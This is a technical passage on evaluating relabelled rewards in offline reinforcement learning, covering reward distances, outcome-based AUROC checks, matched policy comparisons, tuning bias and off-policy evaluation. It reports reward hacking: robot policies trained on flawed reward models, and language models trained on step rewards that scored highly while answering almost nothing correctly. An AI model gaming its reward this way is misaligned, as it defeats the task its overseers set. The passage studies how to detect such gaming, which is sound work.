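|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, with random shaping added | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Maximum-entropy inference | 57.8 | 59.1 | 53.9 | 60.2 |
| Adversarial inference | 56.5 | 60.7 | 57.6 | 63.3 |
| Preferential-trajectory inference | 58.9 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 60.9 |

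SRRD leads in three rows and EPIC in the fourth. The first row favours methods that remove shaping, because the researchers added the shaping to it. More importantly, a method that recognises which agent a reward came from may not predict how a policy trained on one reward would score under another, and the hospital experiment did not test this.

One of their smaller experiments gives the most reason for caution about using SRRD as a pass–fail test. On a 15 by 15 grid, they compared two shaped samples of the same reward. Even with every feasible transition included, the SRRD distance was about 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.33 between rewards that should be perfectly correlated. With samples from four different policies, the SRRD distance ranged from 0.56 to 0.64. EPIC and DARD gave distances between 0.63 and 0.70, close to the 0.71 of unrelated rewards.

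The choice between SRRD and STARC depends partly on computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC requires estimating value functions, which takes almost as much work as training a policy. This is less of a problem offline, because the policy π in STARC's canonical form can be any fixed policy, including the logging policy, whose values are the easiest to estimate from the log. Neither method makes up for actions missing from the log.

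### How far to trust a small distance

A small distance supports the claim that two rewards would lead to similar policies, provided that the comparison covered the transitions those policies make. The upper bound for EPIC states this condition explicitly. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for R₁ and R₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖ is the size of the reward function. K has to be large enough that K times the frequency of each transition in the comparison is at least its probability, at every time step, under either policy. SRRD has the same kind of bound with 32 in place of 16. Its proof also assumes that the states in which transitions start have the same distribution as the states in which they end. Finished episodes violate this, since G and X occur only as endpoints.

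Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is loose. With K = 10 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 permits a loss of 16 times ‖R₁‖. If every reward is 1 or −1, ‖R₁‖ is at least 1, so the permitted loss is at least 16, while the largest possible difference between two policies is 20. If the comparison omits a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite K exists. This happens with D1 and the naive bonus, because the looping policy uses "back", which the comparison omits.

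The bound also concerns exactly optimal policies, and an offline learner may respond differently to two rewards at distance 0. For example, shaping with Φ(M) = 1.2 does not change a distance that ignores shaping, but on D1 it made a learner with a floor of 0 prefer an unseen action. The least-squares test has an advantage here because it estimates Φ, which one can compare with the learner's floor.

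A large distance can be harmless. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same return, so no error in the reward can lead to a worse policy.

All these comparisons need a trusted reward. When evaluating the true reward everywhere is impractical, Gleave and colleagues suggest building one proxy and showing that it lies within ε of the true reward. Any relabelling's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the proxy plus ε. When there is no true reward, they suggest grouping reward models trained in different ways, arguing that a larger group is more likely to be right. However, models trained on the same faulty labels will agree and all be wrong, as members of an ensemble would.

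Because the estimates depend so heavily on the sample, a distance is best compared with distances for known cases from the same log. In the SRRD experiment on the small grid, for example, even equivalent rewards were no closer than 0.58. The evaluator can compute the distance from the original reward to a shaped copy of it, with the terminal potentials at zero, and to a copy with a deliberately harmful bonus. If the relabelled reward is no further from the original than the shaped copy is, and the harmful copy is clearly further away, the result counts in the relabelling's favour.

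## Checking relabelled rewards against known terminal outcomes

A reward distance requires trusted rewards for individual transitions, which many logs lack. If a log records how each trajectory ended, the evaluator can instead compute the relabelled return of each held-out trajectory, using the learner's discount, and compare it with the recorded outcome.

The table below compares the relabelled rewards with the known terminal outcomes for the running example. The last two trajectories are in neither dataset, but D2 contains every transition they use.

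| Trajectory | Result | Original return | Return with Φ(M) = 0.5 | Return with naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, finish | success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Go, back, go, finish | success | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1.634 |
| Quit | failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go, then the recording stops | unknown | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Go and back four times, then quit | failure | 0 | 0 | 1.499 |

### Exact agreement for potential-based changes

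If a change is potential-based, its shaping terms telescope, and the relabelled return of a complete trajectory equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). Relabelling must therefore preserve the differences in return between trajectories from the same start, apart from rounding. If the original criterion gives 1 for a final success and 0 otherwise, a success after N steps has an original return of γᴺ⁻¹, so the evaluator can compute each original return from only the trajectory's result and length.

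The naive bonus fails this test even on D1, because it adds 0.5 to "go, finish" and nothing to "quit". The test also detects several mistakes that break the shaping guarantee. For example, a potential of 1.2 at X adds 1.08 to "quit" and nothing to "go, finish". A constant of 0.2 per step adds 0.2 to "quit" and 0.38 to "go, finish".

If a trajectory stops after T steps in a non-terminal state, its relabelled return includes a remainder of γᵀΦ(s_T). For example, with Φ(M) = 0.5, a recording that stops on reaching M has a relabelled return of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although its original return is 0. An evaluator who knows Φ can subtract the remainder. Otherwise, the exact test works only on complete trajectories.

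Different starting states have different values of Φ(s₀), so the comparison only works within groups of trajectories that share a start. If a robot resets to almost the same position each time, the differences should be almost constant. The test can also miss errors that don't affect any logged trajectory. For example, a bonus of 0.2 on "back" passes on D1, where no trajectory goes back, but on D2 it adds 0.18 to every trajectory that does.

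### Ranking successes above failures

When a reward change is not potential-based, one can test whether trajectories with better outcomes get higher returns. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher return than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

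D2 contains 80 successes and 40 failures, which form 3,200 success-failure pairs. The naive bonus ranks every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1, even though the best policy under this bonus never reaches G. A sign of the problem is visible among the successes, where all 20 trajectories that go back first score higher than the 60 direct ones.

The AUROC is perfect because the failures in D2 are too easy. They all quit at once, whereas a policy trained on the bonus would collect it repeatedly. A trajectory that visits M four times and then quits scores

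0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + 0.81³) ≈ 1.499

which beats the direct success. With a fifth visit it would score 1.714 and beat both kinds of success. The check therefore needs failures that resemble what an optimiser would find.

Here, one can build such a failure by joining logged transitions. "Go", "back" and "quit" all have labels in D2, and the joined trajectory's result is known because it ends at X. Recordings of real robots are much harder to join because camera images rarely repeat exactly.

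The return in this check should be the quantity the learner maximises. Zhang and colleagues instead scored 400 real-robot trajectories by mean reward per step, which keeps long trajectories from scoring highly just for being long. In the running example, however, using the mean would hide the fault. The looping failure averages 0.22 per step and the direct success 0.75, so the failure appears worse even though its return is higher.

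### Order within successes

If some successes are better than others, for example because they are faster or safer, the evaluator should also check that the relabelled rewards rank them correctly. This requires a graded criterion, because with a log that records only success or failure, the evaluator cannot tell which of two successes the user would prefer.

Many robot benchmarks measure whether predicted progress rises steadily during a successful episode. *FLORA* (2026), which presents a set of open models for robotics data, notes that this measure does not show whether a model can detect failures. Its reward model detected 53.3% of the failure steps in 40 held-out, human-labelled episodes, while no baseline exceeded 11.7%.

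In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 700 successful and 300 failed trajectories to measure separately how well rewards track progress and how well they distinguish successes from failures. On the successes, a reward based on general-purpose image features had a rank correlation of 0.957 with elapsed time, compared with 0.125 for a reward based on raw pixels. The pixel reward separated successes from failures better on one of three measures (0.548 against 0.408), but the image-feature reward did better on the other two. Fei and colleagues had selected successes that progressed steadily, so the correlations may be lower on an ordinary log.

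### False positives by type of failure

A reward model can have a good overall AUROC and still give high rewards to one kind of failure. *Robometer* (2026) therefore tests reward models separately on failures, suboptimal attempts and successes. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, classed many failures and suboptimal attempts as successes. VLAC, a model built to judge robot behaviour, rejected many real successes. The paper's own reward model, also called Robometer, did better overall than either.

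In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a type of failure that Robometer scores highly. They instructed a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and sorted its attempts into successes, "wrong-object failures" in which it opened the upper drawer instead, and other failures. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for distinguishing successes from all failures, but only 0.539 for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures.

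The overall figure is a weighted average. If A_W is the AUROC against wrong-object failures, A_N is the AUROC against other failures and λ is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures, then

A = λA_W + (1 − λ)A_N

Most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. They formed at least three quarters of all failures, and A_N was above 0.9, so the overall AUROC looked good. Adding the looping failure from the running example to D2 has the same effect. The AUROC for that failure alone is 0.25, because it scores below only 20 of the 80 successes, but it is one of 41 failures, so the overall AUROC falls only to 0.982.

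Luo and colleagues then trained the robot's policy on Robometer's scores. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.9, which the success rate alone would not have shown. Training on the simulator's true completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, the latter within the margin of error. On a physical robot, with 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and to 10.0% after training on the true signal.

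A failure can become more common without outscoring the successes. Suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy π₀, which measures how far the new policy has moved. Over whole trajectories, the best policy is then

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

When β is large, so that the policy changes only a little, an outcome c becomes more frequent exactly when

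E[r | c] > E[r]

with both averages taken over the starting policy's trajectories. On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes scored above the average, so the rule predicts that both should grow.

A stricter test than AUROC is therefore to compare each type of failure with the average trajectory instead of the average success. On D2, the mean return under the naive bonus is 0.97. A failure that visits M three times and then quits scores 1.23, which is less than any success but well above the mean. AUROC would stay at 1, but the stricter test would flag the bonus.

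The rule's prediction held in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. The comparison group sometimes has to be narrower. In one task, the robot stacked either the right cube or a decoy, and stacking one replaced stacking the other, so the relevant comparison was with successful stacks. The rule also weakens as the policy moves further from its starting point and the highest-scoring trajectories come to matter more than the averages. All these experiments used new interaction, so they do not test whether the rule predicts the behaviour of an offline learner that stays close to its data, although such a learner has a similar objective.

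### Supplying the missing failures

Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failed examples from successful ones in two ways. They kept a video and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the task was complete.

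Each example has a score from 1 (no progress towards the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). No task description appears in both the training and test data, so the test measures performance on new tasks. People checked every test example and discarded those with unjustified scores. The final test set has 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot. Discarding those examples makes the labels more reliable, but it may also make the test easier than scoring an ordinary log.

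RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained on their own data, had the lowest mean absolute error of the 22 models. Its error was 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. Here too, averages can hide large differences between sources. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one subset and 1.366 on another.

The measured benefit of training on constructed failures depends on the test data. When a smaller version of the model was trained without them, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the full test set but hardly changed on the subset with natural failures from a single robot platform (0.806 to 0.797).

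Lee and colleagues also examined whether a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes predicts the success of trained policies. The correlation was 0.83 across three simulated tasks and several versions of the model. They then trained a physical robot through new interaction and measured its success rate in 20 trials per condition.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
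| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

These results support testing on held-out outcomes, but the simulated comparison mainly used successive training stages of one model. It shows that a better-trained version gives better rewards, and is weaker evidence about models that make different kinds of mistakes. An average error also doesn't distinguish many small mistakes from a few large ones. An average error of about 0.67 could mean that the model is one point off on two thirds of episodes, or that it gives full marks to complete failures on one sixth of them, which would be far more dangerous.

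Later work found weaknesses in RoboReward 8B despite its low average error. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, it gave wrong-object failures the same mean score as successes, 0.95. Training on it raised wrong-object failures by 11.6 points and success by 5.9. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a policy on other simulated tasks. The trained policy succeeded 53.4% of the time, slightly below the starting policy's 55.6%, but the difference is small relative to the variation between evaluation runs.

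### Selecting logged trajectories by their scores

Wu and colleagues also used reward scores on fixed sets of real-robot recordings. For each of four tasks, they collected 60 attempts by a starting policy and estimated progress from sampled frames. They duplicated high-scoring attempts, cut promising ones off shortly after their scores peaked, discarded low-scoring ones, and trained a new policy to imitate the rest. This is weighted imitation, not reinforcement learning on relabelled rewards, because the scores determine which actions the policy copies and no learner maximises a return. The method still depends on good attempts scoring higher than bad ones.

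They compared a general-purpose vision-language model, used without further training ("zero-shot"), with a version trained to estimate progress. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | Zero-shot scores | Specialised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
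| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The zero-shot scores raised success on two tasks and lowered it by 11.6 and 28.4 points on the other two. With 60 trials each, the smaller loss and the gain on the giraffe task could be chance, but the drawer loss is too large to dismiss. Comparing the scores with the results of the 60 attempts before training would have taken little work and might have predicted the loss. The tissue task also shows that the same model can help on one task and hurt on another, so the check has to be repeated for each task.

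An AUROC also depends on which policy produced the trajectories. In simulation, Wu and colleagues tested a fixed progress model and found an AUROC of 0.874 on attempts from the starting policy and 0.950 on attempts from the improved policy. A reward model can therefore appear to improve when only the data have changed.

### Outcomes that have already shaped the reward

Checking relabelled rewards against terminal outcomes is meaningless if the reward model was trained on the outcomes of the test trajectories, though it can learn from those of the training trajectories. Test outcomes also shouldn't be used to pick the best of many reward functions, because the chosen function will look better on those outcomes than on new ones.

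Leakage is especially easy when a language model labels completed trajectories. In one baseline, Xu and colleagues give a language model a patient's entire record, including whether the patient died, and ask it to distribute rewards over the treatment steps. They then make the rewards add up to +15 for a survivor and −15 for a patient who died. The undiscounted total therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even if the language model has put the rewards on the wrong steps. Xu and colleagues rightly excluded baselines that include mortality when they compared rewards with mortality.

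Their own reward, medR, contains no direct term for death, because they do not accept mortality as a complete definition of good treatment. They used mortality to evaluate it instead. For each patient they computed

G(τ) = 1(survival) + (1/T) Σₜ 1(|SOFAₜ − SOFA₀| < ε)

where each 1(·) is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. SOFA is a standard score of organ failure, in which higher is worse, and SOFA₀ is its value on admission. They then measured the correlation between G and the total reward. For the chosen rewards, it was 0.68 for sepsis, 0.69 for mechanical ventilation and 0.60 for kidney replacement therapy. They also plotted the death rate against total reward, expecting it to fall as the reward rose.

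These correlations are less independent than they look, because mortality had already influenced the reward twice before the final plot. Xu and colleagues gave the language model each measurement's correlation with mortality when it chose what to include in the reward. They then used the correlation with G as one of three criteria for selecting among candidate reward functions. The plot is convincing only for patients whose data were not used in either step.

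G itself is also questionable, because the absolute value in its second term treats improvement and deterioration in SOFA alike, although Xu and colleagues describe the term as covering increases. A survivor whose organ function improves quickly can score close to 1, about the same as a patient who dies after a long stable period. A survivor who stays as ill as on admission scores 2.

Even a strong correlation between relabelled rewards and survival may reflect how ill patients were at the start. The sickest patients usually get the most treatment and are the most likely to die. MedR subtracts a penalty for treatment, which alone would lower these patients' rewards even if the treatment helped. Comparing patients who were similarly ill on admission would reduce this problem, although the log may omit some of what their doctors saw.

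### Time-outs and missing follow-up

A log may record a time-out as a failure when the trajectory was only unfinished. This can make a harmless relabelling look bad. Suppose Φ(M) = 3 in the running example and 20 extra recordings stop when they reach M. Each has a relabelled return of 2.7, more than any success, because no later step has cancelled the potential. If the log marks them as failures, the AUROC on D2 plus these recordings falls from 1 to 0.67. Subtracting the remainder γᵀΦ(s_T) from each return restores it to 1, because the unfinished trajectories then score 0, below every success.

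If the time limit is part of the task, a time-out is a failure and belongs in the test. If the recording simply stopped, the result is unknown. But an evaluator who leaves out all unfinished trajectories would discard those of the best policy under the naive bonus, which loops forever and never reaches a recorded result. The check is meant to find this behaviour, so the evaluator should examine long unfinished trajectories with high returns separately.

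Missing follow-up raises a similar problem in medicine. For their outcome-based baselines, Xu and colleagues used death before discharge from intensive care instead of death within 90 days. They argue that a policy should be judged only on what it can control, and that penalizing it for a death 60 days after discharge could train it to avoid discharging patients. But under their definition, a patient who leaves too early and dies a week later counts as a success. Reporting both outcomes would show whether the choice affects the results.

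When some terminal outcomes are missing, the evaluator can compute the AUROC under the least and most favourable assumptions about them. The least favourable assumption is that high-scoring episodes with missing outcomes failed and low-scoring ones succeeded. If the two AUROCs lead to different conclusions, the logged data are not enough to decide between them.

### Rare outcomes

A log with thousands of trajectories may contain only a few failures. The standard error of an AUROC of A can be as large as √(A(1 − A)/n), where n is the number of failures or successes, whichever is smaller. With A = 0.85, this upper limit is 0.11 for 10 failures and 0.036 for 100, however many successes there are. Each type of failure needs its own count. If none of 30 wrong-object failures scores above a chosen threshold, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

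When successes are rare, selecting training trajectories by score can let in more failures than successes. On the tissue task, the starting policy succeeded 8.3% of the time. At that rate, if a threshold accepted 90% of successes and 10% of failures, about 55% of the accepted trajectories would be failures.

### Length as a substitute for success

Sometimes a reward separates successes from failures only because their lengths differ. On D2, a reward of 0.2 on every step, with nothing extra for reaching G, gives 0.38 to the direct success, 0.69 to the longer one and 0.2 to "quit". The AUROC is 1, although the reward contains no information about the goal. The nine-step failure from the table would score 1.23, which is higher than both successes. In tasks that end on success, failures tend to be longer, so a fixed cost per step can also separate them from successes by length alone.

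The AUROC of length alone shows how much of the separation length could explain. Comparing successes and failures of similar length is a stronger test, but D2 has no such pairs.

Progress models carry a related risk because their training labels often come from elapsed time. Wu and colleagues, for example, labelled each frame by its position in a demonstration, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A model trained this way could learn what late frames look like without learning what makes an attempt succeed. The test set should include failures that last as long as the successes and end in similar-looking scenes.

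### Step rewards for language models

The same check applies to language models that solve mathematics problems in steps, where the final answer is the terminal outcome. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the correctness of steps and final answers on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. After training with step-level rewards, 46.7% of the final answers were correct. A separate language model judged 85.2% of the steps correct and found no faulty steps in the solutions that reached a correct answer. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the judge's accuracy and includes only 14 correct answers.

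*CoLD* (2025) reports that longer steps get higher rewards regardless of the quality of their reasoning. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) gives an example of a reward model, trained only indirectly on final answers, that keeps giving high rewards after a fatal error. Training a language model to maximise step rewards can make such faults much worse. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained language models on step rewards alone, and the models earned rewards above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers correct.

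## Scoring the trained policy by the original task criterion

Checks on the labels can rule out many bad relabellings, but they can't show how a learner will respond to labels that pass. For that, the evaluator has to train a policy on the new labels and score it by the original criterion. The score means little without a comparison, and the most useful one is with the score of a policy that the same learner produces from the original rewards.

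### The matched comparison

The evaluator trains one algorithm on the same transitions twice, once with the original rewards and once with the relabelled ones. If the resulting policies are π_orig and π_rel, the quantity of interest is

Δ = J(π_rel) − J(π_orig)

where J is the return under the original reward in both terms. In the running example, a learner that finds the best policy for the naive bonus on D2 loops forever, so Δ = 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. On D1, a learner that stays within the data cannot go back, and Δ = 0. Training is partly random, so each J should be an average over several random seeds.

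Everything except the rewards has to match between the training runs being compared, including the preprocessing. For example, Zhang and colleagues standardise each set of rewards before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean shifts each set by a different constant, which can change the optimal policy when trajectories can terminate, so it is better to divide without subtracting.

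Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran such a comparison in *Binary Reward Labeling*. They cut benchmark trajectories into 20-step clips and used the true rewards to generate preferences between pairs of clips. They then labelled every step of a preferred clip +1 and every step of a rejected one −1. They compared these binary labels with a reward model fitted to the same preferences, and with the true rewards on the same states and actions. The table shows four of their nine datasets, with Δ in brackets.

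| Dataset | True rewards | Binary labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 87.1 | 92.2 (+5.1) | 87.5 (+0.4) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 97.7 | 97.6 (−0.1) | 74.9 (−22.8) |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 98.1 | 75.9 (−22.1) | 56.5 (−41.5) |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 94.1 | 28.5 (−65.6) | 24.4 (−69.6) |

Across all nine datasets, the mean Δ is −19.8 for binary labels and −28.7 for the reward model. An evaluator who tested only the two medium-expert datasets would have concluded that binary labels did not reduce performance. The study also included a method that could use the whole benchmark dataset without rewards, but its scores are not a matched comparison because both its data and its labels differed. There seem to be no published replications of this experiment.

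### Why the learner's own numbers cannot serve

Offline learners usually report an estimated value for the policy they have trained. This is an estimate of the relabelled return, so it is not a suitable score for the original task. On D2 with the naive bonus, an accurate learner reports 2.63 for the looping policy, whose original return is 0.

The estimates are not comparable even when the relabelling is harmless. With Φ(S) = 5 and all other potentials at 0, the best policy is still "go, finish", but its value at the start is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. Pessimism also lowers the estimates, while training raises them by selecting overestimated actions, so the reported value may be above or below even the relabelled return.

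### Tuning and checkpoints

The same problem arises when someone has to choose between training runs. Zhang and colleagues measured it in a simulated task in which a robot closes a microwave. They trained policies online with two reward models, Dream2Reward and Robo-Dopamine, and ranked the saved checkpoints by each model's reward. Among the top 20% of checkpoints, the true success rate was 100% for Dream2Reward and 0.5% for Robo-Dopamine. Choosing a checkpoint by Robo-Dopamine's reward would almost certainly have produced a useless policy.

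Choosing by the original criterion avoids this, but the winner's score is biased upward if it comes from the same test episodes used to select it. Suppose eight settings each produce a policy that succeeds half the time. With 20 test episodes per policy, the highest success rate among the eight will average about 66%. If the relabelled method gets eight settings and the original method gets one, relabelling will appear to gain about 16 points even though the policies are equally good. Scoring the chosen policy on fresh episodes removes this bias, but having more settings to choose from is still a real advantage, so the budgets still have to be equal.

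*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) argues that this problem affects the whole field. Many papers describe their methods as offline but choose hyperparameters by running policies in the target environment, often for an unreported number of episodes. Their results then partly reflect the amount of tuning. Some papers also use different hyperparameter ranges for different tasks, which in effect means using a different method for each task. Jackson and colleagues therefore define a method as an algorithm and a fixed range for each hyperparameter.

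Jackson and colleagues' protocol measures how performance changes with the number of episodes used for tuning. The evaluator samples settings from the range, trains a policy with each, and records the scores of many episodes per policy. A simulated tuner is then given eight of these policies at random. It repeatedly picks one, using a rule that balances trying uncertain policies against retrying good ones, and receives the score of a single episode. After N episodes, the tuner selects the policy it estimates to be best, and the protocol records that policy's true average score. Jackson and colleagues repeated this 500 times, drawing from 20 trained policies each time.

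To test a relabelling, one can run the protocol separately for each set of rewards and compare the two curves at the budget the real application allows. The result can depend on this budget. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the protocol on a maze task and found an expected success rate of 80% after 35 tuning episodes and 84% after 200. If no rollouts are possible before deployment, only the start of each curve is relevant, where the tuner must pick a policy without any information.

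Researchers usually chose the published default settings for the benchmark's own rewards, so using those settings for both sets of rewards favours the original ones. Tuning the settings for each set with the same budget is fairer.

The evaluation also needs a rule for choosing which checkpoint to report. Xu, Zhu and colleagues always report the policy from the last epoch of training. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, ran 10 test episodes every five epochs, averaged the last eight tests, averaged again over eight seeds, and reported the highest value of this running average. They point out that taking the maximum without the running average can inflate results. Their own figure is still a maximum over test results, so some upward bias probably remains.

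### How many rollouts are needed

When the criterion is success or failure, the 95% margin on the difference between two policies with n trials each is roughly

1.96 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the observed success rates. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on offline learning with a real robot gives a sense of the numbers. For each of four tasks, they fine-tuned a policy on 50 human demonstrations and recorded 50 further attempts by that policy. Three frozen reward models labelled all 100 trajectories, and a separate critic learned values from each set of labels. During testing, the critic steered the fine-tuned policy towards actions with higher values. The baseline was the same policy without a critic. Each version had 50 trials per task.

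| Source of rewards | Successes in 200 trials | Dream2Reward's lead (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream2Reward | 69 | | |
| Robometer | 56 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 45 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| None (behaviour cloning) | 34 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

Dream2Reward's lead over behaviour cloning is well outside the margin, but its lead over Robometer is not, so this experiment doesn't settle whether Dream2Reward or Robometer is the better source of labels. Dream2Reward did better than Robometer on all four tasks, which is some evidence in its favour, since that would happen at most one time in 16 if the two were equally good. The margins are rough because they ignore differences between tasks, which makes them slightly too wide, and variation between training runs, which makes them too narrow.

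To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. If the true rates were 34.5% and 28%, this would be about 790 trials per policy, nearly four times as many as Zhang and colleagues ran. For 34.5% and 17%, 94 would be enough.

Often the aim is to show that relabelling has done no harm, which is more demanding. The whole interval for Δ must lie above the largest acceptable loss. The lack of a significant difference is not enough, since a very small test would nearly always fail to find one. If both policies have a true success rate of 50%, excluding a loss of 5 percentage points with the same reliability takes about 1,570 trials per policy.

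Robot experiments are usually much smaller. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses 10 episodes per task, which according to its documentation gives a success rate near 50% an uncertainty of about 30 points either way. With 100 episodes, the uncertainty is about 10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a stricter practice by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, which runs 50 trials per task, policy and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, randomizes the order of the policies, and doesn't tell the operators which one is running. With 50 trials per policy, the difference between two success rates near 50% still has a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

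**Matched starts.** Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of trials. Some starts are hard for any policy. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) models each score as the policy's average plus an effect of the start plus noise. The effect of the start cancels when one subtracts the two scores from the same start. For success and failure, let n₀₁ be the number of starts from which only the relabelled policy succeeds, and n₁₀ the number from which only the original one does. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) estimates the change in success rate over N matched starts as

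(n₀₁ − n₁₀) / N

and applies McNemar's test, which asks whether n₀₁ and n₁₀ differ by more than chance would allow. Starts where both policies succeed or both fail don't affect the test.

The number of trials saved by testing both policies from the same starts depends on how often their outcomes differ. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate. That figure fits policies whose outcomes differ on about 30% of starts. With separate starts and success rates of 40% and 60%, each policy would need about 94 trials.

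Suppose two policies were run from the same 200 starts, and the first succeeded 69 times and the second 56, a lead of 6.5 points. If only the first succeeded at 25 starts and only the second at 12, the margin of error on the lead would be 5.9 points, and the lead would be significant. If those counts were 60 and 47, the totals would be the same, but the margin would be 10.1 points and the lead would not be significant. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) works out when published totals settle a paired comparison and when, as here, they leave it undecided. Evaluators should therefore publish the result of every trial.

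Checking repeatedly with an ordinary test, and stopping once one policy is clearly ahead, makes false positives more likely. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level give about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Sequential tests correct for this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) provides one for success rates, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores.

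**Seeds.** More trials of one trained policy say nothing about how a second training run would have turned out. With S seeds and n episodes per seed, the variance of the average score is

σ²_seed / S + σ²_episode / (Sn)

and extra episodes shrink only the second term. This matters for reading published results. On one dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Rajaram and colleagues report 89.6 ± 28.3 for one method and 80.5 ± 48.1 for another, with eight seeds each and 80 episodes per seed. Their standard deviations combine both sources of variation. If nearly all of it came from the episodes, the standard error of the 9-point difference would be about 2. If nearly all of it came from the seeds, it would be about 20. Reporting the two parts separately would resolve this.

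### Estimating the return without rollouts

When the policy cannot be run, off-policy evaluation has to estimate both terms of Δ. All three methods below require the original reward on each logged transition. They should use held-out trajectories, because a policy trained on a trajectory whose return was high by chance will look good when evaluated on that same trajectory.

**Importance sampling** reweights logged trajectories so that they resemble those of the new policy. Let b(a | s) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in state s. The evaluator gives each trajectory the weight

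w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × …

then computes its original return G, and averages wG over the n trajectories. In D1, the logging policy goes with probability 0.6 and always finishes. For the policy "go, finish", each of the 60 successful trajectories gets the weight 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, and each "quit" gets 0. The estimate is 60 × 1.67 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.9, which is correct. With the naive labels, the same calculation gives 1.4.

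A common variant divides Σ wG by Σ w instead of n, accepting a small bias in return for less variance. The effective sample size

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

shows roughly how many equally weighted trajectories the estimate is worth. Here it is 60. If one trajectory had nearly all the weight, it would be close to 1.

This becomes unreliable over long horizons. Suppose a new policy always takes one action, and the logging policy takes that action 90% of the time. After 50 steps, only 0.5% of the logged trajectories match the new policy, so a log of 10,000 trajectories supplies about 50 useful ones. The method also needs b, which in a hospital must be estimated from the same records.

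A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. For example, suppose a policy always goes at S, and at M finishes or goes back with equal probability. On D2, with b estimated from the action counts, direct successes have a weight of 0.875 and longer ones a weight of 3.06. The effective sample size is 55, but the weighted estimate is 0.81, while the true return is 0.756. A quarter of this policy's trajectories go back at least twice, and the log contains none of those, so reweighting it cannot account for them.

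**Fitted Q evaluation** (FQE) works with single transitions instead of whole trajectories. It starts with any guess for the value Q(s, a) of each action and repeatedly fits Q to the targets

r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

with the sum running over the actions a′ available in s′, and with a future value of 0 at end states. This resembles ordinary value learning, except that the target uses the actions of the policy under evaluation and not the best available actions. For the half-and-half policy on D2, it gives exactly 0.756, because it can join logged transitions into trajectories that nobody logged. For the looping policy, it gives 0 with the original rewards and 2.63 with the naive ones. FQE with the original rewards would therefore catch the faulty relabelling.

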